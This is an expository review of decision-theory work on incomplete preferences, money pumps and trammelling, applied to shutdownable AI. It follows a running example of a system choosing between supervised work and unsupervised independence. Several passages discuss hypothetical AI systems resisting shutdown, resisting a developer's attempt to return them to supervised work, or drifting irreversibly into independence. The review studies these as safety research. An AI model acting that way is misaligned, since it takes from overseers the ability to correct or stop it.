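The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths but worse in English, so the teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. These preferences violate transitivity, which would require her to rank Ann above Carol.

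They do satisfy a weaker condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. An agent's preferences have a completion exactly when they meet this condition.

If the teacher must choose one student for a prize, maximality permits Ann or Carol, because she ranks nobody above either. Bradley objects that Carol shouldn't remain eligible when Bob, whom the teacher ranks equally with her, has been ruled out. His rule, Strong Maximality, first eliminates every option that the agent ranks strictly below another. It then eliminates any option that the agent ranks equally with an eliminated one, and repeats this step until nothing changes. In the teacher's case, only Ann remains. If the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, at least one option in any finite set survives. When preferences are transitive,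 as in the running example, the rule permits the same choices as maximality.

Petersen applies this rule to plans, which specify what to do at every later choice. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

- The plan is strongly maximal among those still available.
- The agent did not strictly prefer another plan to it at an earlier point, when that plan was also available.

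In the simple pump, the available plans lead to A, B and A−. The first condition rules out planning for A− at the start, and the second stops the system from switching to A− after it has given up A. In the variant, another plan leads to A+, so the first condition rules out keeping A, and the system takes B or A+ instead. In the longer series, it may keep A or take B, but it never accepts any of the worsened versions.

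Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works against it, and opportunistic if it also avoids non-forcing pumps, never accepting a sure loss or missing a sure gain. His results depend on how the agent approaches a series of choices. A myopic agent considers only the present choice. A naive agent picks the best plan still available, without asking whether it will stick to it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it would carry out. If it can't predict a later choice because it has no preference there, it works out the rest of the decision tree separately for each option it might choose and compares the results.

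| Proposition | Agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, using Strong Maximality | Unexploitable when there is no uncertainty |
| 2 | Naive, using the dynamic rule | Opportunistic when there is no uncertainty |
| 3 | Naive, using the dynamic rule | Stays consistent with its earlier plans under uncertainty, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards |
| 4 | Sophisticated, using Strong Maximality | May fail to be opportunistic |
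| 5 | Sophisticated, using the dynamic rule | Reaches a strongly maximal outcome when there is no uncertainty |
| 6 | Sophisticated, using the dynamic rule | Stays consistent under uncertainty, even if chances depend on its later plans |

All six results assume Suzumura consistency or something stronger. Proposition 4 shows why the dynamic rule needs its second condition. A later choice includes only the remaining options, and one of these can be acceptable among them even though the agent has already passed up something better. For example, A− is acceptable when the only alternative is B, but not when A is also an option.

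Resolute agents choose a plan at the start and carry it out even if they would later prefer to do something else. Petersen gives no separate proposition for them because, by construction, they avoid these losses as long as they choose an acceptable plan.

The propositions show that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every sure loss in a known tree, but not that a trained system would follow the dynamic rule. The results for uncertain trees assume precise probabilities, so they don't cover gaps from unsettled beliefs, as in Bewley's model.

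### What rationality requires and what AI systems will do

Gustafsson's conclusion is about rationality, but AI safety researchers have used similar arguments to predict how AI systems will behave. One version, inspired by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has two premises: agents that don't maximise expected utility are exploitable, and sufficiently advanced AI systems won't be exploitable. The conclusion is that these systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

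Some writers have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that agents who don't maximise expected utility can be exploited. Thornley objects that the theorems they cite don't prove this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't show that agents who violate its axioms will suffer any loss. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does show that every undominated policy maximises expected utility under some probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

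Critics reply that every theorem has assumptions and that informal summaries often leave some out. They also offer small coherence theorems. In one, an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip makes it pay overall. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. This result rules out one kind of cycle, but giving the agent a single price for each move already assumes that it can compare every pair of worlds.

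Another reply is that an exploiter can use any gap to complete a cycle, because an agent with no preference between two options has no reason to refuse a swap. This is true of an agent that accepts every such swap, but an agent that remembers what it has turned down can refuse the one that would complete the cycle. A more promising reply is that complete preferences may be simpler, so training might tend to produce them even if incomplete ones are safe from exploitation. That is an empirical claim, and neither the theorems nor the money pumps establish it.

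Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the prediction, but mainly for other reasons. He interprets preferences as dispositions to choose and suspects, contrary to Thornley, that the money pump for completeness succeeds on that interpretation, though he doesn't defend this suspicion. He instead objects to the link with expected utility because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance, however small, of some bad outcome, which may be unwise but isn't a sure loss.

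Bales then questions whether advanced systems would avoid exploitation. Gustafsson can ignore how likely a money pump is because he thinks rationality shouldn't depend on luck, but the likelihood is crucial for predicting what advanced systems will be like. To run a money pump, an exploiter must know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to offer the right trades. Fraud or force may be easier, and complete preferences don't protect against either. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets.

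Removing every exploitable pattern would also take effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and maximising expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation may bring systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often encounter. That conclusion gives little reason to expect a supervised system to have a complete ranking that includes B, an option it has never been offered.

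### Offers the system does not foresee

Real agents rarely know all the offers they will receive. An agent that gives up A expecting B may find that B is no longer available and only A− and A−− remain. Thornley's policy then rules out both. The agent can still take A−, but the proof that it will always have an acceptable option no longer applies.

Foresight can fail in the variant with A+ too. If the system thinks that giving up A leads only to B, it may keep A and learn too late that A+ was available. Petersen attributes this loss to the system's ignorance rather than to gaps in its preferences, because an agent indifferent between A and B could make the same choice.

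Remembering earlier choices still helps a system handle many unexpected offers. If it has given up A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A−, it can refuse. But each option it turns down can restrict what it will accept later, an effect known as trammelling.

Unforeseen offers do create a stronger case for transitive strict preferences. Suppose an agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. Offered X or Z, it takes Z. It then pays a penny to swap Z for Y and another to swap Y for X. It ends up with X, two pennies poorer than if it had taken X at the start.

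If the agent had known about the later offers, it would have seen that choosing Z led to X minus two pennies, and would have chosen X. It would even pay one penny for X at the start to avoid paying two later. Without those later offers, it might have chosen Z. The agent is therefore paying to avoid more options, which is odd, although it never ends up with something worse than it could have had. An agent with gaps but transitive strict preferences doesn't have this problem, because preferring X to Y and Y to Z would commit it to preferring X to Z.

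### What complete preferences would leave open

Bales points out that even if a money pump showed that advanced systems will have complete preferences and maximise expected utility, we could infer nothing about their behaviour from that alone, because we can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function.

A similar point appeared in the AI safety debate in 2026, in response to the claim that a system maximising expected utility would try to control as much of the world as possible. A utility function can depend on a system's actions as well as their results. For example, a trading system could assign a utility of 1 to copying a skilled trader's legal trades and to making no trade whenever the trader would break the law, and a utility of 0 to anything else. Chess programs, which consider only legal moves, play far better than people without trying to gain anything outside the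 game. On this view, the more important questions are which systems are easiest to train, which companies will want to deploy, and whether limits on a system's goals will last once AI does most AI research.

Completeness would also rule out a gap between A and B without showing which of them the system prefers, or whether it is indifferent.

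## Whether an agent gains by completing its preferences in advance

An agent that plans ahead and remembers what it has turned down can avoid money pumps without filling its preferential gaps. It might still do better by filling them before it receives any offers. That possibility matters for proposals that rely on gaps, such as Thornley's plan to train AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down.

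### Gaps as vetoes on a committee

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. The agent isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent agent would be willing to make either trade. Wentworth models it as a committee with one member who wants pepperoni and another who wants mushroom. The committee accepts a trade only if it leaves neither member worse off.

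Any agent with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences can be represented by a committee of this kind. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences. Two members are enough for preferences over A (supervised work on an assigned project), its slightly better and worse versions A+ and A−, and B (setting its own research agenda unsupervised). One member ranks options only by usefulness to the developer, and the other only by how much the system learns. The committee is the set of utility functions described earlier, with a veto for each, but Wentworth's argument covers only sure outcomes.

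The vetoes also add a rule that a committee with a preferential gap between A and B keeps whichever it already has, as under Bewley's inertia assumption. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley instead defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options when it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

Wentworth's main example of a committee is a financial market, where trades happen only if no trader loses. A market's choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and therefore on the market's history. An individual's choices can also depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but the reverse after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, and so has no preference between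 them.

The committee model describes an agent's choices, not necessarily its internal structure. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* pointed out that having gaps in one's preferences is a much weaker condition than having a mind made of competing parts. Wentworth replied with the conjecture that real committees would be easier for evolution to improve, because changing a member's goals can't introduce a wasteful cycle. A gap in an AI system's preferences is therefore little evidence that it contains one motive for supervised work and another for independence.

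### The pizza contract

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell reversed the earlier conclusion that gaps in an agent's preferences need not leave it worse off. Wentworth credits the change to Nate Soares, who argued that the committee's members could all gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive several offers to swap it for one with another topping. They assign these utilities:

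| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto.

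The contract may leave one of them worse off. Suppose they expect 10 offers of anchovy for mushroom and 40 offers of pepperoni for anchovy over a hundred dinners. If they accept all 50, John gains 70 points but David loses 20.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. John gives up his veto for certain, while David draws a random number when they sign and gives up his veto with probability 1/4. On average, 10 dinners then change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is as common as before, so in effect 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and John and David each gain 10 points.

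John and David can always find suitable probabilities if both kinds of offer occur. Suppose both start out certain to give up their vetoes. If this makes anchovy rarer, as it does here, they lower the probability that David gives up his veto until anchovy is as common as it was without the contract. If it makes anchovy more common, they lower John's probability instead.

### Strong incompleteness

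Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the system prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. This is the pattern of A, A+ and B that the small-improvement test looks for. They make two general claims:

- If preferences are strongly incomplete, some randomised commitment moves probability from a less preferred option to a more preferred one.
- If preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function represents them.

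To see why the last claim holds, suppose the system has no preference between X and Z. Anything better than X must also be better than Z, or the three options would form the forbidden pattern. The options therefore fall into tiers, with no preferences inside a tier, and numbering the tiers in order gives a utility function. Under Eliaz and Ok's regularity condition, the system would be indifferent between options in the same tier. The utility function ranks only sure options, so showing that the system maximises expected utility over gambles would also require independence and continuity.

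The pizza contract removes the pattern whatever the outcome of David's random draw. If he gives up his veto, pepperoni ranks above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy share a tier above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system with them can always gain by committing itself further.

They present the argument as a sketch and admit several problems:

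- John and David judge each trade only by the topping it brings, yet they sign the contract for the sake of later trades. They are short-sighted when trading but far-sighted when signing.
- If they were far-sighted throughout, they would value a topping partly for what they could swap it for. That value changes as time runs out or as they learn more about other people's tastes, so they would need to commit to an adaptable policy instead of a fixed ranking.
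- If they expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although bets or insurance might then help them reach a deal.

### Does a far-sighted agent need a contract?

Thornley, commenting on *Why Not Subagents?*, argues that the contract helps only because the committee ignores later trades. Even without a contract, an agent that follows the Caprice Rule will trade mushroom for anchovy if it knows it can then trade anchovy for pepperoni. A short-sighted agent may miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that preference gaps lead to dominated outcomes, which are worse than others the agent could have had.

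Thornley adds that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences may not reduce its risk of a dominated outcome. Suppose the agent chooses A over B with probability p and might face either of two money pumps. In one, choosing B would have given it a chance to get A+, so choosing A is the mistake. In the other, choosing A would have given it a chance to get B+, a slightly better version of B, so choosing B is the mistake. If the two pumps are equally likely, the chance of a mistake is

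0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Committing the agent to A or B changes p but not the total. If the pump with A+ has a probability of 0.6, always choosing B lowers the risk to 0.4. But the agent then never gets A or B+, and it may not prefer the new chances to the old ones.

The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to choose A in one pump as in the other. A committee that vetoes every swap might instead start with A in the pump with A+ and with B in the pump with B+. It would then miss the better option every time, and committing to either A or B would halve the risk. So whether the commitment helps depends on how the agent's starting position relates to the offers it receives.

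### Trades the agent can't predict

Wentworth replied that being far-sighted isn't enough, because the agent must also know which trades will be available. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. He suspects small decision trees are misleading because they implicitly give most possible trades a probability of zero. He also noted the agents in Thornley's examples are at best indifferent to keeping the gaps in their preferences.

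Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose that after trading A for B, the agent has a 50% chance of being able to swap B for A+, and that it would accept with probability q. Trading A for B is then a lottery with a 0.5q chance of A+ and otherwise B. The agent can compare this lottery with A and take whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, neither choice is a mistake. With the scores in the running example and q = 1, the lottery averages 4 for usefulness and 6 for learning, while A scores 5 and 3, so the system has no preference and may keep A.

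Comparing options state by state can lead to cyclic preferences, as the earlier example with three gambles showed. So keeping A isn't necessarily a mistake, even though the lottery turns out better if A+ becomes available and no worse if it doesn't. Thornley's answer therefore works for uncertainty that the agent can represent. For offers the agent hasn't thought of, he again says that missing them gives the agent no reason to change.

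In the discussion of *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* (2023), Wentworth was fairly optimistic that people could overcome these problems, but he warned that adopting a different decision rule doesn't guarantee that a system's choices will keep revealing incomplete preferences.

### Training as the far-sighted party

Even if an agent has no reason to complete its own preferences, *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that a designer, evolution or an AI system's training process could complete them if the agent is short-sighted when it trades. Thornley accepts that this can happen. But this is a claim about what training produces, not about what advanced agents would do to avoid losses, and designers who want an agent to have incomplete preferences could try to keep them incomplete.

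Thornley (2025) explains in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* how ordinary training could remove gaps in an agent's preferences. Developers often train agents in settings where every action earns a numerical reward and the agent can always tell what state it is in. In these settings, at least one optimal policy takes the same action every time the agent is in a given state. An agent that learns such a policy chooses reliably, so its preferences are complete by Thornley's definition of preference as reliable choice. On other definitions, the agent could choose consistently out of habit and still have a gap.

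Training doesn't always remove random choice. An agent that fetches coffee may keep choosing at random between two identical cups, because its developers have no reason to reward one choice more than the other. Thornley's method for training gaps into an agent makes random choice the best policy. The agent earns less reward if it repeatedly chooses to be shut down after the same length of time, and it can't deliberately alternate because it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before.

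Neither kind of training acts directly on a gap between A and B if B never appears in training. Rewards for supervised tasks could give the system a complete ranking of those tasks, but its attitude to B would still depend on how it generalises. Training on a sealed imitation of B could fill the gap between A and the imitation without determining how the system regards lasting independence.

One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggested that an agent with many gaps is still very close to one with complete preferences, because it lacks only a simple tie-breaking rule. But different rules can lead to very different behaviour. In the running example, some rules rank B above every version of the supervised work and others rank it below them all.

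### Letting others fill the gaps

An agent usually has a reason to protect its strict preferences. If it prefers X to Y and someone reverses that preference, it will later choose Y, which is worse by its present preferences. It doesn't have the same reason to protect a gap. If it has a gap between X and Y and someone makes it prefer X, it will later choose X, which it doesn't currently consider worse than Y. *The Shutdown Problem* lists this as an unresolved issue, because agents might fill their gaps, or let someone else fill them, even when they don't need to.

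Tim L. Williamson has argued that agents will often prefer to keep their gaps, because filling them would lead the agents to make other choices that are bad by their present preferences. Thornley found a short version of this argument unconvincing, though he hadn't read the longer one. The problem could arise in the running example if the system filled its gap by caring only about usefulness. It would then lose one of its strict preferences, as the earlier lottery between A+ and B showed, and might make a choice it now considers worse. A completion would not cause this problem, so Williamson's argument seems strongest against ways of filling gaps that are not completions.

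Thornley suggests that filling gaps in an agent's preferences probably uses some resources. He wants agents to follow a principle, Timestep Dominance, that forbids them from spending resources merely to shift the likely time of their shutdown. The only gaps in his proposal are between outcomes with different shutdown times. Filling those gaps would use resources without improving the results for any given shutdown time, so the principle would rule it out.

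This reply is weaker for a gap between A and B. If the system chooses between them at random, its average scores are 3.5 for usefulness and 5.5 for learning. Suppose it could instead spend a little computing time to settle on supervised work, leaving it with A−, which scores 4 for usefulness and 2 for learning. It has no preference between the random choice and A−, so the computing time alone would not stop it from filling the gap.

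Developers could train a system to prefer supervision before B became available, and a system with a gap in its preferences would have little reason to object. This could also be dangerous, because the system would have equally little reason to object if a user, another AI system or its own later learning gave it a preference for independence. Thornley has considered training agents to value keeping their current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that alone.

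### Committing in advance to an unfamiliar option

In the running example, A corresponds to mushroom, A+ to pepperoni and B to anchovy. The system would commit to accepting some offers to swap A for B and some offers to swap B for A+. B would then rank between A and A+, or in the same tier as one of them. If the system instead committed to ranking B above every supervised option, it would replace supervised work with B but never swap B for A+, which is not an improvement by its present preferences. So even if the contract argument works, it doesn't show that a system would gain by committing to prefer independence to all supervised work.

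The right probabilities also depend on how often each offer arrives, and the system has never received an offer involving B. Suppose it expects ten offers to swap A for B and accepts them all. Each of these swaps lowers usefulness by 3 points and raises learning by 5. Each swap from B to A+ raises usefulness by 4 and lowers learning by 4. Both totals improve only if the system makes more than 7.5 and fewer than 12.5 swaps from B to A+.

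An agent that might receive anywhere from 10 to 40 offers of A+ can't rely on a fixed probability of accepting them. To keep its swaps below 12.5 if 40 offers arrived, it would have to accept fewer than a third of them. It would then make only about three swaps if 10 arrived, and its total usefulness would fall. It could do better by keeping count and accepting one swap from B to A+ for each swap from A to B, but only if enough offers of A+ arrived.

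If B is irreversible, no such offers will arrive. Accepting B would make B more common without ever leading to A+, and the system would have to refuse B to keep it as rare as before. Another commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* raised this problem with the example of a choice between John's life and David's, where whoever died could not be compensated. Wentworth agreed that the argument might fail when a necessary trade has no chance of happening. Completing the preferences would then add a preference that the system never acts on, so it would have no reason to make that change.

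## How later choices fill gaps

A system with a preferential gap between A (supervised work on an assigned project) and B (setting its own research agenda unsupervised) still has to act when both are available. Even if it has no reason to fill the gap in advance, its choice between them might fill it. Choices it made before it encountered B might also fill the gap.

### What a choice can change

Suppose the system takes B when it could have had A. The choice could have any of three effects:

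- Picking: the gap stays as it was. If the same two options came up again, the system could take either.
- Memory: the system's preferences stay the same, but it remembers turning down A and refuses some later options as a result. Under Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down, it would refuse A−, a slightly worse version of A, although it has no preference between A− and B.
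- Preference creation: the system now prefers B to A.

An observer who sees the system reliably take B over A− can't tell whether it is relying on memory of its earlier choices or has formed a new preference for B. Offering A and B again would help, because a system relying on memory could take either, while one with the new preference would take B. Deleting the record of earlier choices would also help, because only the system that had relied on memory could then take A−.

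A system that merely picks never acquires a preference for independence, but it may become independent anyway. If B is irreversible and the system has a 10% chance of taking it at each offer, the chance that it becomes permanently independent within 20 offers is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

### Choices that form a cycle without causing a loss

A system can avoid losses while remembering only what it currently has. Suppose it follows Bewley's inertia assumption and gives up its present option only for one it strictly prefers. An observer might see the following choices, where A+ is a slightly better version of A:

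- The system has A, and someone offers it B. It keeps A.
- The system has B, and someone offers it A+. It keeps B.
- The system has A, and someone offers it A+. It switches to A+.

If the observer ignores what the system had at the start, these choices form a cycle: A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. An exploiter can't use this cycle as a money pump, as they could with cyclic preferences, because the system would have to swap A+ for B and then B for A, and it refuses both swaps. Every swap it does make is a strict improvement, so by Bewley's argument it can't end up worse off.

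The economist Michael Mandler defends choices of this kind in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), which separates two meanings of "preference". If a preference is whatever the agent chooses, completeness is easy to accept, but the agent's choices need not be transitive. Transitivity is plausible when "preference" means a judgment about what would be better for the agent, but it is much less plausible that a rational agent can judge every pair. The standard theory needs completeness and transitivity to hold for the same meaning.

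*Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (Mandler 2004) compares two explanations of why people keep what they have. Behavioural economists usually say that owning something changes a person's preferences, which amounts to treating the same person with different possessions as several agents. Mandler objects that many claims about preferences then become untestable, and that nobody can say whether a decision made the person better or worse off. He proposes that the person's preferences are incomplete and never change. Keeping what one has is then consistent with self-interest, so there is no reason to expect the habit to disappear. Gerasimou (2015) likewise derives status quo bias from a single preference relation that doesn't depend on the status quo, and uses the same relation to explain why people put off choosing.

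These explanations predict different behaviour from a system that has been doing B for a year and declines to return to A. If a developer moves it to A, it will go back to B at the first opportunity if working independently has given it a preference for B, but it will stay with A if its preferences are incomplete and it follows inertia.

With inertia, the order in which options arrive can decide the result even when the system's preferences stay the same. If A, A+ and B arrive one at a time and the system starts with the first, it ends with B in the two orders where B comes first and with A+ in the other four.

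### Whether an earlier choice is a reason for a later one

Inertia describes how an agent behaves, but leaves open whether having chosen something is a reason to continue with it. John Broome addressed a version of this question in 2001. He argued that intentions are not reasons, because if they were, people could give themselves a reason to do something foolish just by deciding to do it. He thought rationality still requires people to follow through on an intention unless they give it up. On this view, a system that has picked supervised work has no more reason to do it than before, and if it drops that intention, its earlier choice gives it no reason against B. On Chang's view, committing to supervised work would give the system a new reason to do it.

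A past choice may also matter because of what it produced. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value* that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. One defence he discusses is that existing things of value deserve a certain bias in their favour. On this view, a system that has half-built a useful research tool might have a reason to keep it that did not apply before the system started building.

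This kind of reason applies only when there is something valuable to preserve, whereas inertia applies to any status quo. Such a reason could also favour independence, because after a few months of B, the system would have unfinished projects of its own and might have to abandon them to return to assigned work.

### The trammelling worry

Remembering what it has turned down protects an agent from money pumps, but it might also remove the preference gaps that AI safety researchers find useful and that Thornley's shutdown proposal requires. Sami Petersen calls this the trammelling concern in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality, his rule for choosing among whole plans, might face so many varied choices that it eventually behaves as if its preferences were complete.

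Petersen and Eric Chen reply with Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require and those the agent actually makes. Suppose an agent with a gap between A and B takes A. It can still take B next time, because every plan leads to A or B, and both are permissible.

In the simple money pump, a harder case, the agent gives up A and then has to choose between A− and B. It will reliably take B, as if it preferred B to A−. Petersen and Chen say this isn't a new restriction, because the agent knew about all three outcomes at the start and A− was never permissible. They compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, its destination is predictable, but it still chose its direction arbitrarily.

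John Wentworth was not persuaded by *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He wrote in the comments that, for the shutdown problem, he doesn't care about the difference between what an agent must choose and what it does choose. As he understands Petersen's rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thinks this "just frontloads all the trammelling". An agent with a gap between being shut down and continuing might arbitrarily pick a plan in which it continues, and then prevent its operators from interfering.

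Petersen answered that the set of permissible plans shows which outcomes the agent doesn't mind switching between. If several are permissible, it has no reason to make one of them more likely. He also denied that the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete. An agent that picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B may pick A+ from the same menu next time, so a ranking with B on top would predict the wrong choice. But he agreed that permissibility isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements.

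Wentworth then restated that he wants an agent to refuse to spend resources on causing or preventing shutdown, but still spend them to get better results within each case. He asked whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule would keep behaving this way in a rich environment. Petersen thought his results were grounds for optimism, but he had not yet formally described an agent that combines his rule with Thornley's other principles.

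The running example supports Wentworth's concern about behaviour. Suppose the system knows that if it takes B, the developer will try to return it to A. It can accept this and end up with A, or use computing time to resist and end up with B−, a slightly worse version of B. The system has no preference between A and B−, so Petersen's rule permits but does not require a plan to take B and resist.

Another commenter raised a version of the money pump in which an agent can swap A for B and then B for A+. An agent that plans ahead won't keep A, but Petersen pointed out that it may still end up with either B or A+, so the gap between them remains. The commenter worried that the agent would reliably make the first swap. If the agent kept running in A and A+ but shut down in B, it would reliably act in a way that affects its own shutdown.

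The two sides are measuring different things, the set of permissible plans and the one plan a system follows. A developer who can run many fresh copies of a system could discover which plans are permissible by seeing the copies choose differently. A developer with one deployed system sees only one plan, and if that plan leads irreversibly to B, it doesn't help that another plan was equally permissible.

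### Options the agent did not foresee

Petersen's reply about permissible plans assumes that the agent knew its options at the start. For agents that didn't, he extends his rule. When preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, the extended rule can be written using the following definitions. Let S be the set of options now open, and let G contain S and every option that was available earlier. An option in S belongs to M(S) if the agent strictly prefers no other option in S to it. M(G) is defined in the same way for G.

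- If any option in S belongs to M(G), the agent must choose one that does.
- Otherwise, it may choose any option in M(S).

Suppose the system takes B over A, expecting no further choice, and then has to choose between B and A−. Both belong to M(S). But G also contains A, which is better than A−, so only B belongs to M(G), and the system must keep B. Petersen counts this as genuine trammelling. The system faced two separate choices and had no preference in either, yet the first determined the second.

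He proves three results about how far this can go, all of which assume that there are no chance events:

- Proposition 7: If the agent discovers new paths but no new outcomes, its choice remains arbitrary. An option that was permissible in the original set is still permissible in any smaller set that contains it.
- Proposition 8: If preferences are transitive, and the available outcomes are all unranked against one another and none is worse than any other outcome, the choice among them remains arbitrary.
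- Proposition 9: If comparability is also transitive, outcomes fall into classes, with everything inside a class ranked and nothing ranked across classes. There are then at least as many outcomes among which choice is guaranteed to stay arbitrary as there are classes.

Whenever the best outcomes of several classes are all available, the agent can choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes (a corollary of Proposition 9).

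Proposition 7 doesn't cover B's first appearance, because B is a new outcome. Proposition 8 applies if we read "any other outcome" as any outcome in G, which is all the proof needs. Suppose the system has spent years choosing among assigned projects, and A+ is the best it has had available. If B then appears alongside A+, both belong to M(G) and the system may take either, so its past choices have not filled the gap.

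The extended rule also has a surprising implication for resistance. When the system foresaw that the developer would try to return it to A, it was free to resist and end up with B−. If the intervention takes it by surprise, G contains B, which is better than B−, so the system must accept A. But if the interruption has set things back enough that only A− is available instead of A, neither A− nor B− belongs to M(G), and the system is again free to resist.

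These propositions assume that the preferences of Petersen's agents already cover every outcome that could appear, even when the agents don't know that a path leads to it. The gap between A and B therefore exists before the agent knows that B is possible. A system that has never represented B has no such gap, and the propositions don't describe how it would form an attitude to B.

### Why comparability is rarely transitive

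Two options are comparable if the agent weakly prefers at least one of them to the other. Proposition 9 needs comparability to be transitive, so if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X must be comparable with Z. Petersen notes that transitive preferences don't guarantee this.

Ordinary gaps violate it. In the running example, supervised work five steps better than A is preferred to both A and B, so it is comparable with each, but A and B are not comparable with each other. The example is typical. As *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* observes, people who think incomplete preferences can be rational usually accept that a large enough improvement to one of two unranked options will often make an agent prefer it.

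Bad options cause the same problem. A day spent idle is worse than both A and B, so it is comparable with both. If comparability were transitive, an agent with a gap between two options could not rank any third option against both of them, however good or bad it was.

Without this assumption, an agent's options don't divide into separate classes, and the effects of memory become less regular. Suppose the system passes up improved supervised work for a training course that scores 1 for usefulness and 9 for learning. The course is then cancelled, and the system unexpectedly has to choose between A (5 for usefulness, 3 for learning) and B (2 and 8).

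| Supervised work it passed up | Options that are worse than that work | What the extended rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps above A (7 and 5) | A | B only |
| Five steps above A (10 and 8) | A and B | A or B |

Turning down a moderate improvement fills the gap in favour of B, but turning down a large one leaves it open. This reversal could not occur in Petersen's separate classes, where better supervised work could never count against B.

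Thornley's proposal fits the assumption better. It leaves a gap between two outcomes exactly when their shutdown times differ, so comparability is transitive for sure outcomes, though it may not be for gambles. Take three gambles with the same chances of early and late shutdown. The first yields 1 coin in either case, the second yields 2 if shutdown is early and none if it is late, and the third yields 3 in either case. The third is better than both of the others, but comparing the first two case by case doesn't rank them. Unless the agent ranks them in some other way, comparability isn't transitive.

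Even when the assumption holds, Proposition 9 guarantees fairly little. Suppose an agent can be shut down in any of three months and can earn from one to five coins by then. There are 15 outcomes, and 75 pairs of them have different shutdown times, so the agent has 75 gaps. The proposition guarantees an arbitrary choice among the three outcomes with five coins, which accounts for only three of those gaps. The result is a minimum on how much arbitrary choice remains, though Petersen describes it as an upper limit on trammelling.

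Choices can close some of the other 72 gaps. If the agent passed up four coins with shutdown in the first month, and then unexpectedly has to choose between three coins with shutdown in the first month and three coins with shutdown in the second, the extended rule requires it to take the later shutdown. Petersen replies that the agent keeps the gaps we want, those between the best outcomes for each shutdown time. That would be enough if the best outcomes were always available, but a deployed agent will often have to choose among worse ones.

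### When B appears after several choices

We can compare the models' predictions by following one system through a series of choices. The system starts with A, and a developer offers it the training course instead, which it doesn't rank against A. If it accepts, the course is cancelled before it begins, and by then A− is the only supervised work left. If it declines, it keeps A. In both cases, B then becomes available for the first time, and we assume it has the same scores as before.

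| Model | What the system does | What determined the result |
|---|---|---|
| Settled preference that favours the course | Takes the course, then B | Its ranking, before any of the choices |
| Picking without memory | Takes the course or keeps A, then takes B or the remaining supervised work | Chance, at both choices |
| Inertia | Declines the course and keeps A when B appears | What it had at the start |
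| Memory | If it took the course, takes B | The path, though chance may have decided the first choice |
| Preference creation | If it took the course, takes B, and would now choose B over A too | The path, in the same way |

The first row follows from the weighted rankings described earlier. With a weight of w on usefulness, the course has a utility of 9 − 8w, compared with 3 + 2w for A, so a system that prefers the course must have a weight below 0.6. Such a system also ranks B above A−, which requires only a weight below 0.75. It therefore already favoured B before it took the course, and taking the course revealed this ranking rather than causing it.

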